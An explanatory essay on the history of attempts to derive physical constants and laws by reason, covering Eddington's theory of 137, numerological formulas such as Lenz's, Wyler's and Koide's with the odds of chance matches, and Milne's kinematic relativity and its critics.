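*Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, a review in the journal *Blackfriars*, outlines the reasoning. Every measurement compares two lengths, and each length is a relation between two things. A measurement therefore involves four things, so Eddington described it with a "quadruple" wave function. (The exponent 256 is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4.) He then calculated the maximum number of independent wave functions of this kind and took it as the number of particles, which assumes that every possible wave function corresponds to an actual particle.

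In *The evaluation of the cosmical number*, Eddington wrote that the number of particles in the universe would by itself be a matter of "idle curiosity". It mattered to him because he thought it also fixed the relative strength of electricity and gravity and the range of nuclear forces. In his last book, however, he gave the number as 3/2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, a quarter less than before.

This change affected the gravitational constant G, which in Eddington's final theory is inversely proportional to the square root of the cosmical number. With the factor 3/2 he obtained G = 6.6665 × 10⁻¹¹ in metres, kilograms and seconds, very close to the value measured at the time. With the earlier factor of 2, the same formula would have given 5.77 × 10⁻¹¹, 13 per cent too small.

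Nobody has measured the number of protons in the universe, so Eddington's error can't be given in standard errors. Durham puts most modern estimates between 10⁸⁰ and 10⁸⁵. Astronomers can estimate the number only for the part of the universe they can observe, while Eddington was counting everything in a closed space of finite volume. Measurements of curvature have not shown that space is closed, so the true number could be infinite.

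*Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles* (2014) points out that Eddington fixed the number of particles before physicists had accelerators to study particle creation. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Eddington counted a positron as minus one electron, so creating an electron and a positron together leaves his total unchanged.

### How the results have aged

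The table compares some of Eddington's final values with modern measurements and with measurements from the 1940s, which are taken from Kragh and Durham. The last two columns show how far his values are from the measured ones, in units of experimental error.

| Quantity | Eddington | Measured in the 1940s | Measured now | Miss then | Miss now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.035999 | no error given | 1.7 million |
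| Proton-electron mass ratio | 1836.34 | 1836.56 ± 0.51 | 1836.152673 | 0.4 | 5.9 million |
| Gravitational constant (10⁻¹¹) | 6.6665 | 6.670 ± 0.005 | 6.6743 | 0.7 | 52 |
| Neutron's magnetic moment (nuclear magnetons) | 1.9371 | 1.935 ± 0.02 | 1.91304 | 0.1 | 53,000 |
| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | 572 | 560 | about 70 | no error given | hundreds |

The errors in the two columns are probably of different kinds. Schelfhout's *History of recommended values for the inverse fine-structure constant* treats the errors of values from before 1952 as "probable errors", which are about two thirds of a standard error. If the older errors in the table are also probable errors, Eddington's results agreed with the data of his time even better than the table suggests.

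Eddington calculated the Hubble constant, the speed at which galaxies recede per unit of distance, first as 528 and later as 572. He took the agreement with astronomers' figures as evidence for his theory. But astronomers had badly underestimated the distances to other galaxies, and the true value is about one-eighth as large. A correct derivation would therefore have disagreed with the data of the 1930s. Eddington had written that we should not put "overmuch confidence" in observational results until theory confirms them, but in this case his theory confirmed an incorrect result.

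Some of his other values count in his favour. In Kragh's table, Eddington's figures for the electron's mass and charge and for Planck's constant are closer to the modern values than the 1940s measurements are. For example, he calculated the electron's mass as 9.10924 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, while the measured value at the time was 9.1066 and the modern one is 9.10938.

This is weaker evidence than three separate successes would be. These constants have units, so Eddington could not get them from pure numbers alone and had to start from measured quantities, such as the Rydberg constant, which physicists know very accurately from the spectrum of hydrogen. He also adjusted his results by various powers of 137/136, some of which change a value by only 0.06 per cent. The 1940s measurement of the electron's mass was off by only 0.03 per cent, so corrections of this size could easily decide which figure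 was closer. His values for the pure numbers, 137 and 1836.34, are a cleaner test, and both are wrong.

### A parody about absolute zero

Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler, three young physicists on fellowships in Cambridge, heard what Bethe later called Eddington's "unbelievable talk" about 137. In January 1931 the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* published their short paper on the temperature of absolute zero. *Making Fun of Arthur Eddington* (Appell, 2012) reproduces the paper in English.

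The paper considers a crystal in which all motion freezes at absolute zero, except that the electrons continue to orbit. It cites Eddington for the claim that each electron has 1/α degrees of freedom, where α is the fine-structure constant, and assigns each proton the same number. Reaching absolute zero therefore means removing 2/α − 1 degrees of freedom, which leaves one for the orbital motion. The paper then equates the temperature of absolute zero with −(2/α − 1) degrees. Since absolute zero is −273 degrees, it concludes that 1/α must be 137.

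The trick is to treat degrees of freedom as degrees of temperature, which Scott (2021) discusses in *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* under the heading "Conflating degrees with degrees". The result also depends on using the Celsius scale, since absolute zero is about −460 degrees Fahrenheit, which would make 1/α about 230.

The editor had not realised that the paper was a joke. In March the journal printed a notice saying that the paper was not serious and was meant to characterise a class of speculative papers based on spurious numerical arguments. Appell adds that Riezler was invited to present the paper at Arnold Sommerfeld's weekly seminar in Munich.

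The parody was unfair in one respect, since Eddington's pure numbers do not depend on any choice of scale. But he did equate a count of degrees of freedom with a measured quantity without showing how one produces the other.

### Critics and sympathisers

In a 1929 letter, Wolfgang Pauli called Eddington's identification of the fine-structure constant α with 1/136 "romantic poetry, not physics". Herbert Dingle later attacked Eddington in print as one of the "new Aristotelians".

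In 1938 Eddington presented his theory at a conference in Poland to an audience that included Niels Bohr, Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes how the younger physicists, especially George Gamow, chose Hendrik Kramers to answer him. Kramers said he seemed to be hearing about another quantum theory that contradicted the ordinary one in many places. Eddington replied that he was trying to do for quantum mechanics what Einstein had done for classical physics. In 1942 Dirac, Rudolf Peierls and Maurice Pryce published a polite paper arguing that Eddington's system differed from quantum mechanics in many important respects and that he had confused the two.

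Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, supported the theory enthusiastically in the late 1930s, but by 1940 he admitted that he could not understand an important part of it. Eddington thought that physicists would understand him once they realised they had to, as they had with Einstein and Dirac. But physicists had put up with the difficulty of Einstein's and Dirac's theories partly because those theories led to successful predictions. Eddington also worked mostly alone. Kragh reports that 70 per cent of the references in Eddington's papers on the theory were to his own work, compared with about 10 per cent in a typical physics paper of the time.

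The mathematician Edmund Whittaker reviewed Eddington's *Relativity Theory of Protons and Electrons* in 1937. He called Eddington "a man of genius", but likened him to Descartes and suggested that his theory described nature no better than Descartes's vortices had. Whittaker still edited Eddington's unfinished last book, which Eddington had worked on until a few hours before he entered a nursing home in his final illness. It appeared in 1946 as *Fundamental Theory*, a title Eddington had not chosen.

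McCrea and Temple wrote before the book was published, but they knew part of its theory from Eddington's lectures in Dublin. They found the lectures too brief to be fully convincing, but thought some of the results so striking that readers could not help wishing them to be true. They left the verdict to later physicists, most of whom ignored the theory. Clive Kilmister analysed it over several decades and published a book on it in 1994. Durham argues that parts of Eddington's theory anticipated quantum field theory, the modern framework for describing particles. Kragh judges that no attempt to revive the theory has been even moderately successful.

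### Borrowed premises and single targets

The *Blackfriars* review identified a basic flaw in Eddington's claim to a priori knowledge. His results would have been as certain as he said if he had used only logic and the fact that physics consists of measurements, but he also needed relativity and quantum theory. Physicists had learned from experiments that the speed of light is the same for all observers and that energy passes between systems only in discrete amounts. Even if every later step were valid, his conclusions could be no more certain than those premises.

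According to the review, the physicist Boris Podolsky found a similar problem in Eddington's derivation of Dirac's equation, which relied on disguised versions of the usual physical assumptions.

The reviewer otherwise admired the theory and was too willing to assume that its deductions were correct. Relativity and quantum theory don't imply that the inverse fine-structure constant equals the number of entries in a symmetric table, or that masses need correcting by a power of 137/136. Physicists can accept both theories and put any value of the constant into their equations. Eddington had to add the connection himself, and he could add another assumption when measurements disagreed with it.

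Eddington's own work on stars shows how he could have avoided this trap. In the 1920s he derived a relation between the mass of a giant star and its brightness. The formula contained a parameter he could not calculate, so he chose its value to fit one star, Capella. With that value unchanged, the formula also fit the other giant stars with good enough data. To his astonishment, it fit ordinary stars like the Sun too, which he had thought too dense for the theory to apply. He had adjusted the parameter to match only Capella, so the adjustment alone could not explain why the other stars fit. For the fine-structure constant he had only one number to match, and he changed the derivation after he knew its value.

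## When a numerical match is evidence and when it is chance

Eddington's 137 is very weak evidence for his theory, but other formulas are harder to dismiss. Some agree with a measured constant to five digits or more, and a few gave the right value before anyone had measured it accurately.

Numerology in physics means matching a measured number with a formula that has no physical mechanism behind it. In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good calls a formula numerological for anyone who thinks nobody has explained it, so a formula can lose the label once someone explains it. Kepler's third law was numerology in this sense until Newton derived it from gravity.

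Physicists have reason to take an unexplained formula seriously if its author had few choices in building it, it gives the right value for a quantity the author did not use in building it, and it still agrees as measurements improve. It remains numerology until it has a mechanism, meaning a theory that would have led to the formula even if nobody had known the number.

### How many formulas could have matched

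In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence paper about the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. The best measurement was 1836.12 ± 0.05, and Lenz pointed out that 6π⁵ is also 1836.12. To judge how surprising this is, we need to know how many other formulas he could have tried.

Suppose F formulas give values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The scale has length ln(range), where the range is the largest value divided by the smallest. A formula matches a target to within a relative error ε if its value falls in a window of width 2ε around the target on this scale, so the expected number of matches is 2εF / ln(range).

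6π⁵ is 1836.118, which differs from the modern value of 1836.1527 by a relative error of 1.88 × 10⁻⁵. For a million formulas with values between 1 and a million, ln(range) is 13.8, so the expected number of matches is 2 × 1.88 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ / 13.8, or about 2.7. Someone who searched the whole family should expect to find two or three formulas as close as Lenz's, even if none of them had anything to do with protons.

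A few constants and operations can produce more than a million formulas. In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) combined three constants using two operations. They chose the constants from the numbers 1 to 9, π, e and three less familiar ones, and the operations from a list of seven. This gives 14³ × 7², or about 134,000, expressions. One more constant and one more operation would give 13 million.

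But assuming that values are evenly spread can make chance matches seem more likely than they are. Amir and colleagues counted the values of their expressions and found that most were small and many were duplicates. Only 1.2 per cent of five-digit numbers like 1836.1 matched an expression, so they concluded that Lenz's result was at least mildly surprising. Allowing more named constants raised the figure to 42 per cent. Even at 1.2 per cent, someone who tried to match fifty measured ratios would find 0.6 matches on average.

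The result depends heavily on which formulas we count. If Lenz had announced in advance that he would try only aπⁿ, with a from 1 to 9 and n from 1 to 6, he would have had 54 formulas and an expected 0.0003 matches, but he made no such announcement. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* had the same problem with the strength of the weak nuclear force. It compared the simplest formula for the measured value with the simplest formulas for 300 neighbouring intervals. The measured value looked typical of its neighbours with four elementary functions allowed, but with five it had a formula so simple that the odds against it were 50 to 1.

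Good tried to take simplicity into account by scoring each formula. The score was the number of correct digits minus the formula's complexity, also measured in digits. He estimated complexity partly from how often various numbers and operations appear in two physics articles. A formula gets a negative score if it takes more digits to specify than it gets right. Of seven formulas he scored for the proton-electron mass ratio, only 6π⁵ had a positive score, with 4.7 correct digits and a complexity of 3.8. Another had 6.2 correct digits but a complexity of 11, and one of Good's own formulas scored −4.4.

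Lenz's formula is nevertheless wrong. In 1971 it still agreed with the measured ratio of 1836.109 ± 0.011, but only because that measurement was too low by four times its stated error. The formula's value now differs from the measured ratio by about 1.1 million standard errors. Good's score was a reasonable guide to whether the formula deserved attention, but ruling it out required better measurements.

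### Balmer's formula and Prout's hypothesis

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found a formula for the wavelengths of the four bright lines in hydrogen's visible spectrum: 364.56 × m²/(m² − 4) nanometres, with m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. The formula matched the measurements to within about one part in 40,000, but Balmer could not explain it.

Balmer chose the number 364.56 to fit the data, so only three of the four hydrogen wavelengths test his formula. Visible wavelengths cover about a factor of two, so the chance that a random formula matches any one of them to within 1 part in 40,000 is about 2 × (1/40,000) / ln 2, or 7 in 100,000. The chance that it matches all three is about 4 in 10 trillion. Even a search through a million random formulas would have had less than one chance in two million of finding such a match.

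Balmer then calculated a fifth line, at 397 nanometres, without knowing whether it existed. A physicist in Basel told him that astronomers had already seen it in the light of white stars, along with several more lines that fitted the formula. Those measurements predated the formula but tested it as well as later ones would have, because Balmer had not used them. Balmer's formula is the n = 2 case of a more general one, 91.14 × n²m²/(m² − n²). Setting n to 1 or 3 gives further series in the ultraviolet and infrared. Theodore Lyman and Friedrich Paschen found lines from both in the early twentieth century.

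In 1913 Niels Bohr supplied a mechanism for Balmer's formula. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n², where n is a positive whole number. When it drops from level m to level 2, it gives off light with a frequency proportional to 1/4 − 1/m², which is Balmer's formula rewritten for frequency. Bohr also calculated the formula's constant from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant. His result was within about 6 per cent of the measured value, roughly as close as the measurements of those quantities allowed.

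Chemists had an earlier success with an inaccurate formula. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. This is false, since chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5. But Good checked a 1960 list of 49 atomic weights and found 27 within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The excess occurs because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have almost the same mass, and many elements are mostly a single isotope.

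Good would not be surprised if 6π⁵ were partly right, as Prout's rule was. The comparison overstates the evidence for Lenz's formula, because Lenz matched only one number, while dozens of atomic weights supported Prout's rule.

### Wyler's formula and its rivals

In 1969 the Swiss mathematician Armand Wyler published a formula for the fine-structure constant α:

α = (9/8π⁴) × (π⁵/(2⁴ × 5!))^(1/4)

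Wyler's formula gives 137.036082 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant. *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* (*Physics Today*, 1971) reported that this was within a third of a standard error of the best measurement, 137.03602 ± 0.00021. Wyler had quoted a less accurate experimental value, about 137.039, so newer data had moved towards his formula. One theorist thought Wyler might well be right, because playing with numbers was very unlikely to produce such good agreement.

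Readers soon showed that other formulas matched the measured fine-structure constant as well as Wyler's did. Ralph Roskies, in *A new pastime*, had a computer try combinations of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, and in less than 30 seconds it found five. Another reader had noticed that 4π³ + π² + π, which is far simpler, gives 137.0363 for the inverse of the constant, also within a standard error of the latest measurement. In a letter printed with Roskies's, the physicist Asher Peres calculated how many products of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π should match by chance. By his method, about 0.3 formulas no more complicated than Wyler's should do so.

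Wyler replied that his formula, unlike the others, came from a theory connected with the physical world. He had computed the volumes of several abstract regions associated with a symmetry group that extends the one leaving Maxwell's equations unchanged. But nobody could explain why a ratio of such volumes should equal the strength of a force. *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles* adds that he started from an equation for a particle that interacts with nothing, whereas α measures an interaction. It also reports an argument that he used a wrong coefficient.

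Wyler's theory seemed to succeed again in 1971, when he derived 6π⁵ for the proton-electron mass ratio. Matching two constants would normally be much better evidence for a theory than matching one. But the mass ratio is wrong, and his inverse fine-structure constant now differs from the measured value by about 4,000 standard errors.

Agreement with every measured digit is not enough to show that a formula has a physical basis. In *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy* (2010), Dattoli built a formula from π and 137 that matched the constant's experimental value to its last significant digit, and stated that the formula had no physical motivation.

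Such formulas also contradict each other about where α comes from. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) collected ten papers on α from viXra, an online archive for unorthodox work. Different papers derive it from the packing of spheres, the electrical energy of crystals and the golden ratio. At most one of these explanations can be right, so the others must match α by chance or because they were fitted to it.

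### Why a short formula for 1/137 is unlikely

In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, claimed to have derived the fine-structure constant. He linked the work to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but mathematicians did not accept the proof. *The Fine Structure Constant* (Atiyah, 2019), a set of slides for a talk, lists 137.035999139… beside π and e as a constant of mathematics. These digits exactly match the experimental value recommended in 2014. The last two digits were uncertain, so a genuine calculation would probably not have reproduced them.

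Sean Carroll (2018), in *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant*, argued that no derivation of this kind should be possible. One reason, which he credits to his fellow physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, is that α changes with the energy at which it is measured. Short-lived pairs of particles and antiparticles surround every electric charge and partly screen it. Particles that collide at higher energy get closer together, where there is less screening between them, so the force is stronger. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026) gives α as 1/137.036 in the limit of low energy and about 1/128 at the energy equivalent to the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force.

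Carroll does not consider this objection decisive, because the low-energy limit is still a single number. His stronger objection is that this number depends on the properties of many other particles. As the energy falls from a high value E to the low-energy limit, a particle with the electron's charge and mass m, expressed as an energy, adds approximately (2/3π) ln(E/m) to the inverse constant. Starting from the W boson's rest energy, the electron adds about 2.5 and the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, about 1.4.

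If the muon were twice as heavy and the fine-structure constant kept the same value at high energy, its inverse at low energy would be about 136.89 instead of 137.04. A formula that contains only π and whole numbers does not depend on the muon's mass. Its result could still match the measured 137.036, but only if the masses of all the charged particles happened to have the right values.

The high-energy value is also derived from more basic constants. In the Standard Model, electromagnetism and the weak force come from a single theory with two constants, and the inverse of α is the sum of a part from each. At the W boson's energy, the two parts are about 30 and 98. In *On the Calculation of the Fine-Structure Constant* (1989), David Gross similarly argued that if a deeper theory combines the forces, it will probably fix a single constant at an energy about 17 orders of magnitude higher, and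 α might then emerge as a by-product.

Carroll likens the search for a formula for α to deriving the average temperature in Los Angeles, though he admits he could be wrong. His argument makes a short formula unlikely, but it doesn't show that α can't be derived. A theory that determined all the masses and charges would also determine 1/α, which is about 137.036, through a long calculation. Balmer had an easier target because a hydrogen atom has only two parts and the force between them is simple.

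### Koide's relation and the mass of the tau

The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau. In 1982 the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide published a relation between their masses. If e, μ and τ stand for the three masses, it reads

(e + μ + τ) / (√e + √μ + √τ)² = 2/3.

The ratio would be 1/3 if the three masses were equal and would approach 1 if one of them were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is exactly halfway. *A note on Koide's lepton mass relation* restates the relation geometrically as a 45-degree angle between two arrows in three dimensions, one whose components are the square roots of the masses and one whose components are all equal.

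Physicists knew the masses of the electron and the muon accurately, so they could use the relation to calculate the tau's. It gave 1776.97 million electronvolts (MeV), while the measured value was then 1784.2 ± 3.2, more than two standard errors higher, as Koide (2018) recalls in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?* In 1992 the BES experiment in Beijing obtained 1776.9, with an error of about 0.5. That measurement relied on only 14 events, according to *Overview of tau lepton physics at a super tau-charm facility* (2026). Saad (2026), in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations*, gives the accepted value as 1776.93 ± 0.09. The prediction is within half a standard error of that value.

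Koide's relation disagreed with the data when he proposed it, and later measurements came closer to it. Neither Lenz nor Wyler had a success like this. But the odds against its being luck are not enormous. Suppose that in 1982 the true mass was equally likely to be anywhere within three standard errors of the measured value, a range of about 19 MeV. A random guess in that range would have had about a 1 per cent chance of being within 0.1 MeV of the true mass. If a hundred physicists had each published a formula, we would expect about one to do as well as Koide.

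Koide himself raises a version of Carroll's objection to his relation. Like α, the masses in a quantum theory change with energy, and a relation derived from such a theory should normally hold for these changing masses. But Koide's relation holds for the measured masses of free particles. With the masses at the energy of the Z boson, another carrier of the weak force, the ratio is 0.19 per cent too large, which is more than 90 times its margin of error.

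In 2009 Yukinari Sumino proposed that a family of undiscovered particles cancels the effect of the changing masses. Koide finds the idea attractive but sees serious faults in Sumino's version, and he helped develop a modified one. He had also built a model with a new field whose state of lowest energy gives exactly 2/3, but he had to assume the form of the field's energy. Experimenters have found none of the new particles.

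Saad combines Koide's relation with a recent one for neutrinos, in which a ratio built from their masses should equal √2. The measured ratio is 1.418, within 0.3 per cent of √2. This is much weaker evidence than Koide's match, since a thousand formulas with values between 1 and 1,000 would give about 0.8 matches that close by chance. Saad then looked for mathematical patterns of masses that satisfy both relations and agree with other measurements, and found 400 combinations. Even if both relations are exact, many underlying theories remain possible.

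## Milne's laws from the equivalence of observers

Unlike Eddington, Wyler and Koide, who tried to explain numbers, the Oxford astrophysicist E. A. Milne (1896–1950) wanted to derive laws. In the 1930s he tried to derive the expansion of the universe, special relativity, the laws of motion and even gravity from one main assumption, that observers in every galaxy see the same overall picture of the universe. Cosmologists call this assumption the cosmological principle and still rely on it, but Milne's theory, kinematic relativity, has few defenders left.

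### Clocks and light signals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Milne counted as real only what some procedure of observation could reveal. Nobody has seen space curve or stretch, so he left curved and expanding space out of his theory. He gave his observers clocks, light signals, and instruments for measuring angles, but no rulers, because he thought nobody could define what it means for a ruler to keep its length when it is moved.

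Suppose observer A sends out a flash at time t₁ and sees its reflection from a distant galaxy at t₂. A assumes that the light took equally long each way, so the reflection happened at (t₁ + t₂)/2 and the galaxy was then at a distance of c(t₂ − t₁)/2. Radar measures distance in the same way.

Now suppose that A and observer B were together when both their clocks read zero, and have moved apart at a constant speed ever since. In simplified form, Milne's route to special relativity is as follows:

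1. A sends a flash when A's clock reads t₁. It reaches B when B's clock reads some multiple of this, kt₁.
2. A and B are equivalent, so the same factor applies to light going from B to A. The reflection therefore reaches A at k × kt₁ = k²t₁.
3. By A's definitions, the reflection happened at time (k² + 1)t₁/2 and distance c(k² − 1)t₁/2. Dividing distance by time gives B's speed, v = c(k² − 1)/(k² + 1).
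4. B's clock read only kt₁ at the reflection. A therefore finds that B's clock runs slow, by a factor of 2k/(k² + 1), which equals √(1 − v²/c²).

If k = 2, for example, a flash that A sends when A's clock reads 1 year reaches B when B's clock reads 2 years, and returns to A when A's clock reads 4 years. A concludes that B was 1.5 light years away after 2.5 years, and so is moving at 0.6c.

A flash that bounces off some third object gives the full Lorentz transformation, the equations that convert one observer's times and distances into another's. If A places the reflection at time t and distance x, the flash left A at t − x/c and came back at t + x/c. It passed B on the way out when B's clock read k(t − x/c), and on the way back when it read (t + x/c)/k. Applying the same definitions to these two readings gives B's time and distance for the reflection:

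t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²) and x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²).

Part of this result is a matter of definition. The mathematician William McCrea noted in Nature's *Science and Peace* issue (1937) that the constant speed of light becomes a convention in Milne's theory. *The One-Way Speed of Light and the Milne Universe* (2020) similarly argues that we would observe exactly the same universe even if light reached a galaxy instantly and came back at half its usual speed.

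The second step, however, is not a convention, and reason alone cannot justify it. Suppose A and B use sound instead, with A standing in still air and B moving away at 0.6 times the speed of sound. If A shouts at 1 second, the sound reaches B at 2.5 seconds, and B's reply reaches A at 4 seconds. The factor is 2.5 on the way out and 1.6 on the way back, because A is at rest in the air and B is not. Nineteenth-century physicists expected light to behave like this in the ether, and it took experiments to show that it doesn't.

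### A universe that expands in proportion to time

Milne next imagined a whole universe of galaxies that all started from one event, with every speed below that of light. After a time t, a galaxy with speed v is at a distance r = vt. Its speed is therefore r/t, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, as Edwin Hubble had observed in 1929. *Expanding space, redshifts, and rigidity* (2019) derives a Hubble constant of 1/t for this universe. The value of about 560 that astronomers accepted in the 1930s implied an age of about 1.7 billion years. Today's value of about 70 implies 14 billion years, close to the standard age of 13.8 billion.

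No force drives this expansion. The fastest galaxies are furthest away because they have travelled furthest, like runners in a race. *Testing General Relativity on the Largest Scales in the Years 1915-1955* (2022) quotes Milne's claim that the expansion has "nothing to do with gravitation", and adds that most physicists found his theory contrived. But McCrea admired how simply it explained why the expansion began, a question that had troubled cosmologists who used general relativity.

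The Lorentz transformation allows a cloud of galaxies to fly apart without violating the cosmological principle, even though such a cloud seems to have a centre. Suppose A sees B recede at 0.6c and, beyond B, a galaxy C recede at 0.88c. The Doppler factor k is 2 for light between A and B and 4 for light between A and C. These factors multiply, so k between B and C must be 2. B therefore sees A recede at 0.6c on one side and C recede at 0.6c on the other, and has as good a claim as A to be at the centre. For every observer to see the same picture, Milne needed infinitely many galaxies, crowded towards an edge that recedes at the speed of light.

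### Two kinds of time

Milne noticed that his observers could also mark their clocks differently. If t₀ is the present age of the universe, they can replace the time t with

τ = t₀ + t₀ ln(t/t₀).

On the old clocks, which read t, light from galaxy A reaches galaxy B at k times the reading at which it left. Multiplying t by k adds t₀ ln k to τ, the reading on the new clocks, so every flash takes the same time to travel from A to B and the galaxies are at rest. On the new clocks the universe also has no beginning, since τ goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero.

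Milne thought that both time scales apply in nature. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane explained in *Nature* that chemical events seemed to follow t, or kinematic time, while the Earth's rotation followed τ, or dynamical time. Haldane hoped this would help explain evolution, since animals might have been impossible in the remote past if chemical reactions then released less energy per unit of dynamical time.

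The idea implies that time kept by atomic clocks and time kept by planetary orbits should now be drifting apart by about one part in 14 billion a year. Radar and laser measurements of the distances to planets and the Moon, timed by atomic clocks, have ruled out a drift anywhere near that large.

### Dynamics "without recourse to experience"

In a 1937 paper Milne wrote that it was possible to derive the laws of dynamics rationally, "without recourse to experience". He compared physics to geometry, whose facts the Egyptians had found by measuring and the Greeks had turned into theorems. He hoped that a description of what the universe contains would serve as axioms, from which the laws of physics would follow as theorems. Otherwise, he argued, there would have been two creations, one of matter and another of laws for it to obey.

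Symmetry determines the acceleration of a free particle that moves along with the galaxies around it. The universe looks the same from the particle in every direction, so its acceleration can't favour any direction and must be zero. If the particle moves past those galaxies instead, its direction of motion is special, and symmetry implies only that any acceleration must lie along that line. A theorist needs another premise to determine whether the acceleration is zero and, if not, how large it is.

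Milne also relied on experience more than his slogan suggests. He admitted in Nature that he had identified the two time scales by comparing the dynamics he had deduced with Newton's empirical laws. In the same issue, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained that Milne had postponed the three tests that Einstein's theory had passed. Jeffreys expected Milne's theory to agree with an earlier theory, which made Mercury's orbit turn in the wrong direction.

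### The quarrel with Eddington and Dingle

Milne had begun his campaign with a short article in Nature in July 1932, less than a year after cosmologists had settled on an expanding universe governed by general relativity. He and Eddington were already opponents over the structure of stars, a subject on which Eddington turned out to be right. The University of Hull's *Edward Arthur Milne (1896-1950)*, written by Milne's daughter, recalls that their arguments drew an eager audience to the Royal Astronomical Society.

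Later in 1932, Eddington defended curved space as essential to any understanding of the universe. In a 1935 review of Milne's book, he remarked that he did not find physicists at the Cavendish Laboratory "flashing light-signals at each other", since almost all of them used rulers. The remark is now dated, because radar came into use within a few years and the metre is now defined by the distance light travels in a set time. Eddington was deriving laws by reason himself, so he could hardly object to Milne's doing the same. He objected mainly to Milne's treating the geometry of spacetime as merely a way of describing observations.

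In 1934 the astronomer Willem de Sitter raised a different problem, that the cosmological principle concerns what distant observers see, and nobody can ask them what they see. In the same year the cosmologist George McVittie judged that experiments could not distinguish Milne's theory from general relativity, and that the choice between them was almost entirely a matter of taste.

Herbert Dingle, the astrophysicist who called Eddington a "new Aristotelian", thought the whole approach betrayed science. MacTutor's *Herbert Dingle* describes him as a self-taught former clerk who believed that scientists should collect data before forming a hypothesis. His article "Modern Aristotelianism" appeared in Nature on 8 May 1937. A Portuguese translation, *Aristotelismo moderno* (Dingle, 2005), preserves its two opening quotations, one from the Royal Society's charter of 1662 on promoting knowledge by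 experiments, and the other Milne's sentence about doing without experience. Dingle wrote of delusions, traitors and treachery. He attacked Milne most fiercely, but also Eddington and Dirac. Dirac had just proposed that gravity weakens with time.

Nature printed sixteen replies on 12 June, including one from each of Dingle's three targets. Several correspondents took his side. Jeffreys argued that anyone can write down a definition, even of a plane equilateral right-angled triangle, but only experience can show that something in nature fits it. He added that without induction, there is no reason to expect the next case to fit.

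The cosmologist Gerald Whitrow replied that Dingle's rules would have excluded Copernicus, because he had no observations that the old Earth-centred astronomy could not explain. The physicist C. G. Darwin wrote that in discovering the laws of nature "foul means are perfectly fair". McCrea argued that a theory should be judged by how few and simple its hypotheses are, how many phenomena it predicts and how closely the predictions agree with observation. On this view, scientists should see whether Milne's attempt succeeded instead of objecting that he had made it.

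McCrea was defending the hypothetico-deductive method, but Milne claimed more than that for his theory. Milne said that nobody would have complained if he had used the uniformity of the universe as an ordinary hypothesis alongside the known laws. Instead, he used it in place of those laws, and wrote that his theorems would hold "in their own right" whether or not nature matched them. Dingle saw that if no observation can count against the theorems, there is no point in appealing to observation.

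Dingle also ridiculed Milne's answer to a question about a rigid bar reaching from Earth to a distant galaxy. Milne had said that the galaxy would move away from the end of the bar if the bar was rigid on the kinematic scale, but not if it was rigid on the dynamical scale. His answer was consistent, but it meant that observers, by choosing a scale, could choose whether the galaxy's motion away from the bar counted as a fact.

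Haldane made the simplest objection to Milne's slogan, that the cosmological principle itself rests on observation. The principle assumes that our position is not special, which would have seemed fantastic to Aristotle or Ptolemy. People came to believe it because astronomers had found that the Sun is one of a vast number of stars in one of many galaxies.

In a prize lecture published in 1943, Milne conceded to Dingle that he no longer thought anyone could deduce physics completely without reference to phenomena. The Royal Astronomical Society elected him president in the same year.

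### The metric that cosmologists kept

By then, Milne's opponents had put his method to better use. The American cosmologist H. P. Robertson had shown little enthusiasm for kinematic relativity in 1933, but after reading Milne's book he asked a more general question. If observers have only clocks, angle-measuring instruments and light signals, and the cosmological principle holds, what geometries are possible? Robertson published his answer in 1935, and Milne's former student A. G. Walker reached the same one independently. It is now called the Robertson-Walker metric, a formula for the separation ds between two nearby events:

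ds² = c²dt² − a(t)² [dr²/(1 − Kr²) + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)].

The coordinates r, θ and φ label the galaxies and stay fixed as the universe expands. The number K is 1 for spherical space, 0 for flat space and −1 for hyperbolic space. The scale factor a(t) describes the expansion, so if a doubles, the distance between any two galaxies doubles too. While light travels to us, its wavelength stretches by the same factor as a. Astronomers write this factor as 1 + z, where z is the redshift.

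Alexander Friedmann and Georges Lemaître had used such geometries in the 1920s to solve Einstein's equations. Robertson and Walker derived the form of the metric from symmetry, without using those equations. *Resolving Hubble tension with the Milne model* (2020), which favours Milne's theory, describes the metric as the most general one for a universe that is the same everywhere and in every direction.

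This success counts against Milne's larger claim, made in 1937, that the uniformity of the universe by itself implies the laws that matter obeys. A uniform universe can have any of three kinds of curvature, and its scale factor a(t) can grow, shrink or do both in turn. Cosmologists use general relativity to work out a(t) from the amounts of matter and energy in the universe, which they have to measure.

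Milne's universe is the case where a = ct and K = −1. Its space is hyperbolic if "now" means the moment when every galaxy's own clock shows the same time, but flat, as Milne had called it, if a single observer's clock defines "now" everywhere. He obtained this case by assuming that galaxies move at constant speeds and that special relativity holds across the whole universe.

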